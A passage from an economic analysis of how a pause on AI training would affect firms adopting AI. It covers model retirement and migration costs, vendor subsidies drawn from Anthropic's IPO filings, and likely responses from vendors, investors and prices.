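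Platform changes also affect who succeeds. When Apple and Google moved their phone platforms to a new generation, leading app developers found it harder to stay ahead. Developers could also gain by building early on new interfaces, even those that did not work on older versions. By analogy, a halt would protect the software company whose claims reader already leads the market, and that company might invest more. A start-up hoping to overtake it with a better model would lose its chance and might build less, which could cancel out the leader's extra investment.

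### Why sellers may change their products too often

If customers dislike frequent replacements, a seller should be able to charge more for a product that it promises not to replace. *The neo-Luddite's lament* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 2000) explains why a software monopolist might release too many upgrades anyway. In its model, the old version can't open files made with the new one, although the new version can open old files.

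These numbers are invented to fit their formulas. A seller has 60 customers and expects 40 more next year. A new version would be worth $55 more to each user, but learning it would cost each existing customer $100. Being able to open another user's files is worth $1.20. If everyone uses the new version, the improvement is worth $5,500 and the relearning costs $6,000, a net loss of $500. But an existing customer who keeps the old version can't open the 40 newcomers' files and so loses $48. Upgrading is therefore worth $55 + $48 − $100 = $3 to each existing customer, so all 60 upgrade.

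The seller ultimately bears the $500 loss, because customers who expect the upgrade will pay less for the first version. It still releases the upgrade because by then the first customers have paid, and new customers will pay more for a better product. The seller would do better if it could commit in advance to not releasing the upgrade.

Ellison and Fudenberg also consider customers who differ in how much they value the product. The seller then cares most about the customer who is only just willing to buy, and may ignore larger losses among the others. In some cases, banning the upgrade leaves people better off overall. But Ellison and Fudenberg warn that their results aren't a call for immediate government intervention.

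Some of their assumptions fit hosted AI models. Customers pay to adapt to each new version, newcomers usually want the latest one, and a provider can't easily commit to holding back new versions. The assumption about shared files mostly doesn't fit, since the insurer's claims reader works just as well if every other insurer uses a different model. Without such network effects, Ellison and Fudenberg find no excess of upgrades, because the seller should release every improvement and does so. Their seller also has no competitors, though they note that the threat of one could push it to develop an upgrade. AI companies face actual rivals, so that pressure is probably stronger for them.

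Their customers, however, can keep the old version for as long as they like. Retiring a hosted model takes that choice away, which can do harm even without network effects. If shared files had no value in the example, the 60 existing customers would keep the old version, the 40 newcomers would buy the new one, and the release would create $2,200 of value. If the seller then shut down the old version, each of the 60 would have to spend $100 for a $55 improvement, turning the $2,200 gain into a $500 loss. Retirement would be justified only if keeping the old version running cost more than $2,700.

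Ellison and Fudenberg assume that an extra copy of ordinary software costs nothing to produce. An AI provider, however, has to devote servers to an old model, so some retirements are probably worth the loss to customers. Still, only retirement caused the loss in the example. A halt would stop new releases, which did no harm there.

### Customers' own inventions and skills

Users usually have to do some work before a new technology is worth much. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this work co-invention in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996). Users experiment to discover what the technology is good for. This process can be complicated and uncertain, and it can hold back the benefits of technical progress. At the insurer, co-invention might mean finding out which claims the model should read first and which should go straight to a person.

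A training halt would not stop co-invention. Few firms have redesigned their workflows, which suggests that firms have fallen behind in working out what to do with existing models. If so, they could continue this work for years without needing a better model. They also would not have to repeat experiments whose results did not carry over to a new one.

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* makes the opposing argument that as technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer improve, research and development in the industries that use them becomes more productive. On this view, each experiment at the insurer would yield more with a better model, so a halt would lower the return on co-invention as well as its risk. Both arguments may hold at different times, because firms would have plenty of untried uses at the start of a halt, but the best ones would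 run out.

Staff skills follow a similar pattern. Suppose an experienced claims handler saves ten hours a week with the current model and can't improve much further. A new model behaves differently, so the saving drops to eight hours at first but reaches thirteen after some months of practice. A halt would avoid the early loss of two hours a week but also prevent the later gain of three. Jovanovic and Nyarko assume that practice with any one technology has limited benefits, which implies that such gains would eventually outweigh the skills lost in switching. But some of those gains would never appear if new models arrived before the handler had finished learning the previous ones.

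### Builders who want the next model

Some builders would lose more from a halt than they gained, because their plans depend on better models. The assistant for complex claims costs $150,000 and brings in $40,000 a year, so it loses $30,000 over three years with today's model. If a new model doubled the yearly benefit after one year, and adapting the assistant cost $30,000, the three-year benefit would be $200,000 and the total cost $180,000, a gain of $20,000. The insurer would therefore build the assistant if it expected the new model, but cancel it if it expected a halt. Other products would not work at all with today's models, so using those models for longer would not make the products worth building.

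*Prompt Migration* (2025) puts the number of major language model releases at two or three in 2020 and 15 to 18 in 2024. New models often bring better performance and features but also more work for builders, who have to adapt to them. The paper proposes making migration easier, using an enterprise search application called Tursio as its example.

Some developers design their tools from the start so that models can be replaced. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) presents a tool that chooses among five coding models according to their past results. Retesting every new version in full would be expensive, so the tool tests it only on the problems that the old version failed. The paper proposes a full test once a year. In a trial that replaced all five models, the partial test ranked the new ones in the same order as full testing, apart from one tie.

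This shortcut assumes that a new version can still solve whatever the old one solved. Xu and Wu found that new versions often fail individual questions that the old ones solved, even when the average score rises. The shortcut may be good enough for choosing between models, but an insurer would still need to know which claims the new version had started to get wrong.

Most public code shows little such preparation. In 94% of the migrations that Kim examined, developers had written the model's name directly into the program. Only 3% took place in software that already had an extra layer for switching between models, and another 4% added one. Experience didn't seem to help. Among 85 projects affected by at least two model retirements, 73% of migrations were late, both the first time and afterwards. Developers can hope for a better model without preparing their code for it, but the figures suggest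 that only a minority could easily switch to a new one, at least among those who publish their code.

### Stability without a halt

An AI provider could give builders a stable platform and still train new models. Makers of operating systems often support selected versions for years while they release newer ones. If a provider promised to run a model for three years, the insurer's audit would earn its $70,000, and the insurer could still move to a better model if one was worth the cost. A halt would give the insurer the same return on its audit, but no newly trained model to move to.

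Such a promise could also be more useful for planning than a moratorium that a government renewed every six months. A three-year contract would give the insurer a known end date, and damages if the provider broke the contract.

Providers may not want to sign a binding promise of long support. Kim argues that they would lose few customers by giving longer notice, since few customers switch providers after a model is retired. But that also means a provider loses little by keeping notice short. In Ellison and Fudenberg's model, the seller gains from a binding promise because customers pay more at the outset. An AI provider would have to weigh that income against the cost of the servers. It could charge more for long support, so that only firms whose systems are closely fitted to a particular model would pay for it.

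The models themselves need not disappear. According to Kim, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, though storing weights is much cheaper than keeping a service running. A firm can also download an open-weight model, such as the Qwen model that Verint chose, and run it for as long as it has the hardware and staff, but it would have to accept whatever that model does worse than the best hosted models.

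### A halt without stability

A ban on training would not require providers to keep old models in service. They could still retire the less popular ones to free computing capacity, and firms that had built on those models would have to migrate even though nothing better had come out.

Models can also change while their names stay the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) describes updates that providers make to hosted services without announcing a new version. These can alter the format of answers, the limits on what a model will do, or its performance on a particular task. Some would continue during a halt, because providers can change filters or hidden instructions without training, and most proposals would allow safety patches. Chishti and Oyinloye suggest that customers write down how the model must behave, test the riskiest areas, and block any update that fails.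 Blocking works only if the customer has an older version or another model to fall back on, so it too depends on what providers agree to keep running.

A model that never changed would still become outdated as the world changed. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested how well language models write code for software whose APIs have changed. When the models had only a description of the change, 43% of their code ran. When they also had the API's documentation, 66% ran. A firm could keep an old coding model useful for some time by giving it current documents, but about a third of the code in the test failed even with them. The insurer would face the same problem as claim forms and insurance law changed. If the halt also banned fine-tuning, the insurer would have to handle every such change through prompts, documents and the software around the model.

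## Tracing how vendors and investors pay for adoption today

The insurer's calculations so far take the price of using a model as given, but that price may not cover the vendor's costs. If so, some firms have adopted AI that they wouldn't buy at full cost, and they may drop it once nobody else pays the difference.

People use the word "subsidy" for at least five things:

- prices too low to cover inference
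- prices that cover inference but not training
- free access to chatbots, and free model weights
- help from salespeople, consultants and engineers that the customer doesn't fully pay for
- investors' money and cloud credits for firms that build on models

One way of paying for adoption can shrink while another grows, because different people fund them for different reasons. For example, a vendor that loses money on every request must be hoping for a later gain, while a vendor that pays a partner a commission on each sale is sharing money it has already earned.

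### Anthropic's accounts

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated the accounts through the end of September. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to go public next year.

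The table uses figures from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. An asterisk marks figures calculated by subtracting later quarters from totals for longer periods.

| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4* | 5.6* | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40* | $2.08 | $1.72 |
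| Operating profit or loss | −1.7* | +1.0 | −0.6 |

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the compute figures include the cost of training new models, so they don't show the profit margin on inference. But Anthropic's total compute cost in the third quarter was 58 cents per dollar of revenue, so inference cost no more than that.

Anthropic also pays fees to the companies that resell its models. In the first half of the year, about 17 cents of each dollar of revenue went to those fees and 55 cents went to compute, leaving 28 cents for everything else. On average, Anthropic's customers pay more than their requests cost to run, though some may pay less.

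### Prices below the cost of inference

Customers on flat-rate subscriptions are the most likely to pay less than it costs to serve them. Anthropic's individual plans run from $20 to $200 a month. Subscribers pay nothing extra for another request until they reach their plan's limit, but Anthropic still has to pay to run it. Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and usage charges brought in the other 79%.

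A vendor can charge a subscriber less than list price and still make money. Claude Opus 5.5 costs developers $20 per million tokens of output, so a $200 plan is cheaper than list price once the subscriber has received more than ten million. If Anthropic spends 40 cents on inference for each dollar of usage at list prices (an invented figure), it loses money on that subscriber only after $500 worth of usage. A programmer who leaves an agent running all day might pass that point. Subscribers who pay every month and rarely log in would cover some of the loss, and investors would have to cover any loss on the plan as a whole.

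Larger organizations get less of this flat-rate bargain. Anthropic's self-service plan for them starts at $20 per person per month, plus usage at the same rates developers pay. Enterprise users who don't write code still cost their employers less than $75 each per month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, the insurer could give a hundred office staff access for under $90,000 a year.

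A vendor can shrink the flat-rate subsidy without changing the advertised price by including less usage in a plan. Anthropic's prospectus lists changing usage limits as a risk, along with wrong answers and the retirement of models that customers have built on. A firm that designs its work around a generous limit therefore relies on a term the vendor can change at any time.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI sells below cost. Sacra describes OpenAI's price cuts for developers as aggressive, and Parekh expects the company to set prices with Anthropic's margins in mind now that those margins are public. OpenAI could be taking losses to win customers, or its smaller models could be cheap to run, in which case the low prices aren't a subsidy.

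### Prices that cover inference but not training

Anthropic's customers didn't pay the full cost of its models in 2025. Revenue was $4.6 billion, while compute cost roughly $7.4 billion. (The compute figure combines Sacra's figure for the first nine months with a fourth-quarter estimate based on Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.) Investors had to cover the difference, as well as salaries and other costs.

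Investors may have been paying only for training. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous analysis, puts Anthropic's training costs in 2025 at $4.1 billion. If that is right, the remaining compute, for inference and everything else, cost about $3.3 billion, which revenue would have covered. An anonymous figure is weak evidence, but it fits the common description of AI companies as profitable on each request and unprofitable overall.

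That description no longer fits Anthropic very well. In the second quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of $974 million after paying for training. It lost $567 million in the third quarter, but *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes two explanations from the company. It had spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity reserved for years, and had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion.

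Anthropic's shareholders still cover part of its payroll, because it pays staff partly in new shares, which dilute existing holdings. Its adjusted profit margin of 15% excludes share-based pay and donations. Working backwards from that margin gives share-based pay of about $1.1 billion in the third quarter, or 6% of revenue. A small subsidy of this kind may therefore remain, depending on how one treats the shares and donations, but it is much smaller than the one in 2025.

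Other developers' prices may not cover the full cost of a model, because a lab with fewer customers has to spread the cost of training over fewer sales. A price war could push even Anthropic's prices back below the full cost.

A model also seems to have little time to earn back its training cost. Lorica reports that models Anthropic released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Most of the projects in Kim's study were far slower to switch, but both findings can be true if the customers who spend the most switch quickly and small projects lag. Vendors may also switch chat subscribers to new models automatically.

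Lorica concludes that each expensive generation of models has to attract enough extra demand to justify its cost. If no new generation came out, some of the revenue would presumably continue, because some customers would keep paying for the old model.

### Free chatbots and free weights

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026. Many of them use the free version, and OpenAI has to pay for their inference with investors' money or revenue from other sales. This makes commercial sense because some free users will later buy a subscription or ask their employer for one.

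Advertisers are starting to share the cost of running chatbots. OpenAI has begun testing ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, a cheap subscription. Anthropic responded with a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would stay ad-free. If ads covered the full cost of a chatbot, it would need no subsidy, and OpenAI could keep it going without a better model to sell later. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the cost the ads cover.

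An employer gets little directly from a free chatbot. The insurer couldn't run its claims reader on one, and it might forbid staff to paste in customers' records. But it benefits indirectly because employees arrive already knowing how to use a chatbot, which could shorten the training included in its integration cost.

Free weights are a more useful gift to a company. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and other companies can run it without paying for its training, which Moonshot and its investors funded. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi model. A firm without its own servers can buy access to Kimi K3 from a hosting company such as Fireworks, paying for inference and the host's profit.

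This subsidy also reaches firms that don't use open-weight models. Lorica sees prices falling as such models improve, because customers have an alternative. A developer that stops publishing new weights still can't practically take back those that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Salespeople, partners and engineers

Anthropic appears to spend heavily on winning customers. *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) reports that its sales, marketing and partnership costs rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026. That was almost a fifth of its revenue.

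The headline's $2.7 billion is the increase in fees to "channel partners", the companies through which Anthropic sells, and most of it isn't a subsidy. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The customer pays for that share in the price, as a shopper pays for a supermarket's markup.

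Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, or about $7.8 billion. The three cloud companies kept about 35 cents of each dollar spent there if they received nearly all the partner fees, and less if some went to consultants and other partners.

The remaining $350 million to $470 million of the $3.17 billion, or 2% to 3% of revenue, covers advertising and everything else. Anthropic may record its own sales staff's pay elsewhere in the accounts. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company had only 5,300 employees at the end of September. It had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 in a year, so it could not have placed an engineer with each of them even if every employee had been an engineer.

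Instead, Anthropic relies heavily on other firms to help its customers, and subsidizes those firms' training. In March 2026 it committed an initial $100 million to its Claude Partner Network for training, certification and joint marketing. By September, 150,000 people at 4,000 organizations held its certificates. The $100 million averages $25,000 per organization, far less than the insurer's million-dollar integration cost. CRN, the trade publication that Haranas writes for, has also reported a $100 million investment in a residency program for deployment engineers.

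The partners also spent their own money. Caylent, a consulting firm, set up a group dedicated to Anthropic's products and increased its certifications from about 100 to more than 1,300 during the year. Its chief executive, Val Henderson, told CRN that Anthropic was sending it more potential customers. Caylent expects to earn this money back in fees, so an insurer that hired it would get a better-trained consultant but would still pay for the work.

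Some large customers probably get more. Anthropic and the data company Snowflake have a $200 million partnership that includes selling to businesses together, and PwC uses Claude internally and in its work for clients. Such deals combine purchases, marketing and technical help, so it is hard to tell how much of the help is free.

### Investors' money and cloud credits

The software company that sells the claims reader can get two kinds of support that the insurer can't. It can raise money from venture investors and use it to charge customers less than it spends on inference. A cloud company may also give it credits for a set amount of free computing. Cloud companies hope that a start-up that builds its product on their service will stay after the credits run out.

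Credits can cover a lot of usage in a simple product. Suppose a claim takes 10,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so each claim costs six cents. A $100,000 credit would pay for about 1.7 million claims if the start-up could spend it on Claude.

A credit's cost to the cloud company is harder to work out than its value to the start-up. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models and rents it computing capacity. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. If a start-up spends a Google credit on Claude, Google keeps part of the sale, and some of Anthropic's part may come back to Google as rent. The credit's face value therefore overstates what Google gives up. It also doesn't reliably measure how much AI the credit pays for, since start-ups spend credits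 on storage and databases too.

Subsidies from companies that resell Claude don't appear in Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue, or $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them resells Claude at a loss, Anthropic records an ordinary sale while that customer's investors pay for part of the final user's adoption. Anthropic's profits therefore can't show that users' payments cover the full cost of AI adoption.

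Anthropic has so far spent only about $10 billion of the money it raised from investors. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its revenue since the start of 2023 was about $21 billion, so it used about one dollar from investors for every two from customers. It spent nearly all of that investor money before 2026, because in the first nine months of this year its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

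Investors are now mainly backing future capacity. Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some payments running to 2045. It owes $69.8 billion of this in the year from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than one quarter's sales.

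Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel 70%, by value, of the seven main contracts described in its first prospectus, so it would owe that money even if customers didn't arrive. Williams (2026) writes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the company's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to earn back what it has promised to spend. Until then, the risk falls on lenders and on shareholders, who put in another $81 billion when the company listed.

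Today's adopters also benefit from this. More servers should mean fewer usage limits, and long-term capacity costs less than the short-notice capacity that pushed Anthropic into a loss in the third quarter.

### Whether subsidies drive adoption

Vendors believe this spending works. Anthropic expects its sales, marketing and partnership costs to keep rising as it invests in activities "to drive continued adoption". But a company would spend the money whether it attracted new users or took them from a rival, and only new users increase overall adoption.

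**Lower prices.** *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, the third quarter's usage would have brought in about $17.6 billion. So average prices fell by about 3%, while usage, valued at the old prices, grew by about 52%. Even if each 1% cut in price had raised usage by 3%, a strong response, lower prices would explain only a fifth of the growth.

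This calculation probably understates how much cheaper the work became, because a model that needs fewer tokens to finish a job saves the customer money even when the price per token stays the same. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. But the price reductions came with new model versions that may also have been better, so the accounts can't separate the effect of lower prices from that of better models.

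Growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the quarter of these price cuts. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though others blamed the season. If Mowshowitz is right, buyers cared more about quality than about small differences in price.

OpenAI's low prices have coincided with heavy use. In one week of August, its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter warns that tokens don't translate directly into users or spending. Developers also tend to use the cheapest model for the work that takes the most tokens, and a developer who switches from Claude to Luna adds to Luna's total without being a new adopter of AI.

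Higher prices would be a better test of dependence on subsidy, because they would show which customers leave. Whether the insurer would leave depends on how much inference each task needs. If it handles 500,000 claims a year at six cents each, its bill is $30,000. Doubling the price would cut the claims reader's yearly benefit from $500,000 to $470,000, and the insurer would still keep it. An agent that investigated each claim in detail might use twenty times as many tokens, which would cost $600,000 a year at the current price. That is more than the whole benefit, so a firm running such an agent would care a great deal about price.

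Survey answers fit the cheaper case. In Smith's figures for North Carolina, only 7% of firms with no plans to use AI called it too expensive. But they were judging today's prices, and more might have called it too expensive at unsubsidized prices.

Customers who pay by usage have also spent more over time. By September 2026, customers that Anthropic already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Many began with very small purchases, as Lorica notes, so the increase is less dramatic than it sounds. Still, Anthropic earns 79% of its revenue from usage, so cheap flat-rate plans are unlikely to explain its growth.

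**Free access.** A free chatbot lets someone try AI without asking for a budget, which probably leads to at least some paid adoption. Even large user numbers don't show how much, because people who try a free chatbot are already interested in AI and might have adopted it anyway. A fair test would give free access to randomly chosen firms, withhold it from others, and compare how many in each group were using AI a year after the offer ended.

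**Help with deployment.** The evidence on deployment help comes from vendors and their partners. PwC has reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, and Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Neither figure shows what would have happened without help. A firm that hires consultants to redesign a process has usually already decided to change it, and employees who have access to Claude may not use it.

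Help with integration should still matter more than cheap tokens to firms like the insurer, because it reduces the larger cost. If free engineers did a tenth of the integration, the insurer would save $100,000, which is more than three years of inference for its claims reader. But Anthropic's figures include only small direct subsidies for such help, so the largest documented flows of money go to things that matter less to this kind of adopter.

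### Which flows depend on future models

A vendor that profits from each request has a reason to keep selling even if it never releases another model. The table orders the flows from least to most dependent on future models.

| Flow | Who pays now | Dependence on future models |
|---|---|---|
| Partner fees and help with deployment | Mostly customers, through the price; partners and vendors pay for some training | Low for fees, moderate for training programs |
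| Prices that cover inference but not training | Investors at labs that lose money; mostly customers at Anthropic | Low for models already trained, high for the next ones |
| Free chatbots and free weights | Investors, paying customers and, increasingly, advertisers | Moderate, and lower as advertising grows |
| Prices below the cost of inference | Light subscribers or investors | Low where light subscribers cover the cost, high where investors do |
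| Investors' money and credits for builders, and capacity built ahead of demand | Venture investors, cloud companies and vendors' shareholders | High |

Training is the largest item that investors have paid for, and they funded today's models in the hope of future ones. But once a developer has trained a model, that money is spent whatever the developer charges. The developer then gains from selling the model at any price above the cost of inference, even if it never trains a successor.

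Selling inference below cost can also pay off without a better model. A vendor may expect the same model to get cheaper to run as chips and software improve, or expect customers to stay when it raises the price. If neither is likely, the vendor must be counting on having something better to sell those customers.

Investors' money is the most exposed to a halt because it depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. Sacra values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 19 times its annualized revenue in October. That growth could in principle come from more firms buying the present models, but by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up the development of better AI. Lorica adds that spending less on research might raise Anthropic's profits for a while but would give competitors an opening. Both arguments depend on competitors continuing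 to train new models, which they would not do in a general halt.

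## Predicting how vendors and investors would respond to a halt

Suppose a vendor has revenue of 100 a year. It spends 40 on inference, 20 on sales and support, and 70 on research and training, so it loses 30, which investors cover. If a halt let it cut research and training to 15, it would make a profit of 25 without raising prices or spending less on helping customers.

A halt therefore doesn't force vendors to withdraw help. This vendor needed investors to pay for training, so without training it no longer needs them. The size of the old training budget doesn't matter, because a lab that had been spending 150 on research would also make a profit of 25 if it cut that spending to 15. The remaining 15 would pay for safety patches, software that runs the model more cheaply, and better tools around it.

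The result depends more on the inference margin. The invented vendor keeps 60 cents of each dollar after paying to run the model. The technology analyst Benedict Evans puts the widely reported figure at 40 to 50 cents in *Ways to think about token pricing*. The blogger thomaaaskirk cites estimates of about 70 cents for Anthropic in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*. At 45 cents, the vendor would still make a profit of 10.

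Two other assumptions matter more. One is that the vendor believes the halt will last, and the other is that it can stop paying for the computing it used for training. Each of the last two columns below changes one of these assumptions.

| | Before the halt | Lasting halt | Short halt, vendor stays ready to restart | Lasting halt, 40 of training compute under contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
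| Inference | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sales and support | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Research and training | 70 | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| Unused computing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Profit or loss | −30 | +25 | −10 | −15 |

During a six-month moratorium, a vendor would probably keep most of its researchers and chips, because rivals would start training again the day the moratorium ended. The vendor would save a little money but still need investors. A vendor is most likely to turn a profit under a long halt, but investors would also have the least reason to keep funding it then.

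### Investors, debts and contracts

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are under pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. A lasting halt would probably lower their share prices. But a shareholder who sells gets the money from another investor, not from the company, so a vendor that no longer makes losses could survive a low share price.

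A low share price would still hurt vendors in some ways. They pay staff partly in shares, and employees would ask for more cash if the shares looked less valuable. A vendor that was still losing money would also find it harder to raise more, so it would have to cut research before its cash ran out. Cutting quickly would greatly reduce its losses. The invented vendor would lose only 2.5 over a year if it reduced research spending evenly from 70 to 15 during that year, compared with 30 if it kept research at 70 in the hope that the halt would collapse.

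Long-term contracts to rent chips are a more serious problem, because the vendor owes the money even if a halt bars it from training on them. Anthropic is in this position with most of its largest contracts. In the last column of the table, the vendor could break even by cutting sales and support from 20 to 5, and a lender worried about repayment might insist on that cut.

But the same contracts give the vendor a strong reason to look for customers. It has already paid for the extra chips, so serving another customer costs it almost nothing apart from electricity. If it used the chips to handle 50% more usage at the same price, revenue would rise to 150 and its computing bill would stay at 80. With sales and support still at 20, the loss of 15 would become a profit of 35. Cutting the sales budget would save at most 20. A vendor with enough cash to get through the first year or so should therefore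 spend more on winning customers, while one without that cash might have to spend less, even with the same chips and contracts.

The vendor could also rent the chips to someone else. To break even, it would need to recover about 38% of what it pays for them, which looks easy while computing is scarce. saanyaojha's *The Compute Crunch* describes the price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rising 48% in about two months, and the cloud company CoreWeave raising its prices by 20% and asking for commitments of several years. But a general halt would leave every frontier developer with spare chips at once, and rents could fall a long way.

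Investors in start-ups have more power over adoption, because a start-up that sells below cost needs their money to keep operating. A halt would make the claims-reader company a safer investment, since no better model could replace its product. But its investors might also expect its market to grow more slowly, or might have lost so much on shares in AI labs that they stop investing in AI. The company's accounts can't show which reaction would be stronger.

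### Whether early customers are still worth paying for

Suppose a vendor could win a bank's business by lending it an engineer for a year, at a cost of $150,000. The vendor would then earn $60,000 a year from the bank, after paying for inference. If such customers usually leave after three years because a rival has a better model, the vendor can expect to earn $180,000 from the bank. That is more than the engineer costs, so the vendor should lend the engineer.

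During a halt, no rival could win the bank over with a much better model. If the bank stayed five years instead of three, its business would be worth $300,000 to the vendor, which could then afford to offer even more help. But if rivals with similar models forced prices down and cut the vendor's margin to $20,000 a year, the bank's business would be worth only $100,000, and the vendor would not send its engineer. Over a five-year stay, the margin must be at least $30,000 a year to justify sending the engineer.

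A halt's effect on the help vendors give customers depends on how easily those customers can leave. thomaaaskirk thinks leaving is easy, because a programmer can switch models by changing one option in a coding tool. Large software companies are making it easier still. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the analyst Ben Thompson that Microsoft's office products will rotate through models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft itself and open-weight developers (Thompson 2026, *Frontier Overhangs*). A customer of such a product might not notice when the model changes.

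A fine-tuned or audited system is much harder to move to another vendor's model than a chatbot or coding tool. Vendors would therefore have the most reason to pay for help with these systems, where winning a customer could mean years of revenue. For chatbots and coding tools, they would have more reason to cut prices.

Even then, a customer has to use a lot of AI before a vendor can justify providing an engineer for free. The insurer's claims reader costs $30,000 a year to run at list prices, which would leave the vendor about $18,000 at a 60% margin. A vendor that spent $100,000 on free integration work would need more than five years to earn it back. It has little reason to offer that work with or without a halt, so firms like the insurer have little free help to lose. An agent that investigated each claim in detail, at $600,000 a year, would leave the vendor $360,000 at the same margin,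 more than enough to pay for an engineer.

Vendors might also change when they offer help. At the start of a halt, they would compete for firms that hadn't yet chosen a model, knowing that rivals would find it hard to win those customers away later. They might spend heavily for a year or two. Once most firms had chosen, vendors would have fewer customers to compete for and would spend less on sales, even if no investor demanded it.

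### Where lower prices would come from

A halt would free training chips, and this could make inference cheaper fairly quickly because much of the hardware used for training can also run models. Evans describes the price of AI as settling between what it costs the seller to run the model and what the work is worth to the buyer. While computing is scarce, sellers can charge closer to the buyer's limit. A large supply of spare chips would push prices towards the seller's cost.

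This would be a one-time fall, though, and growing use could absorb the spare chips. Thompson argues that AI agents use so much computing power that customers need all the capacity now under construction. If so, a halt would end the shortage sooner but might not leave a lasting glut.

Most of the long-run fall in prices has come from new models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize research at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. Across five tests of mathematics, science and games, the researchers found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

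o3 itself didn't become 725 times cheaper to run. OpenAI trained another model that did the same work with far less computing. The same thing happened in November 2026, when Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. A customer who wanted that saving had to move to the new model.

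Better hardware explains much less. Roodman and Bye say that AI has been getting cheaper six times as fast as computing. If that compares yearly rates of decline, computing gets about a third cheaper each year, far less than a 13-fold fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate the causes by looking only at open-weight models, to limit the influence of changing profit margins, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left an improvement of about threefold a year from better algorithms, most of which presumably reaches customers through newly trained models.

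The wording of the halt would determine whether this saving survives. GPT-6.2 Sol was cheaper than Astra but did not have a higher overall score. OpenAI could train another model like it if the rule banned only more capable models, but not if it banned all training. The table shows how the price of a job that costs $1.00 today could change if vendors passed on all their savings.

| What continues | Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after three years |
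|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (no halt) | 13-fold | 8 cents | 0.05 cents |
| Training cheaper models of equal capability, and cheaper computing | About 4.6-fold | 22 cents | 1 cent |
| Cheaper computing only | About 1.5-fold | 65 cents | 28 cents |

The middle row multiplies the threefold gain from algorithms by the yearly fall in the price of computing. This estimate is probably too optimistic for a long halt. Researchers often find ways to make models cheaper while trying to make them better, so a ban on trying to make them better would also slow progress on making them cheaper. Roodman and Bye also find that the cost of reaching a particular score falls by about 66% a quarter at first, but only half as fast two years later. During a halt, models would not reach new levels of performance, so no new periods of rapid decline in cost would begin.

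The bottom row may be too pessimistic, because chips have recently improved at running models by more than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, because of improvements such as faster memory and better connections between chips. These figures measure capacity, not price, but a training halt would not affect this kind of gain.

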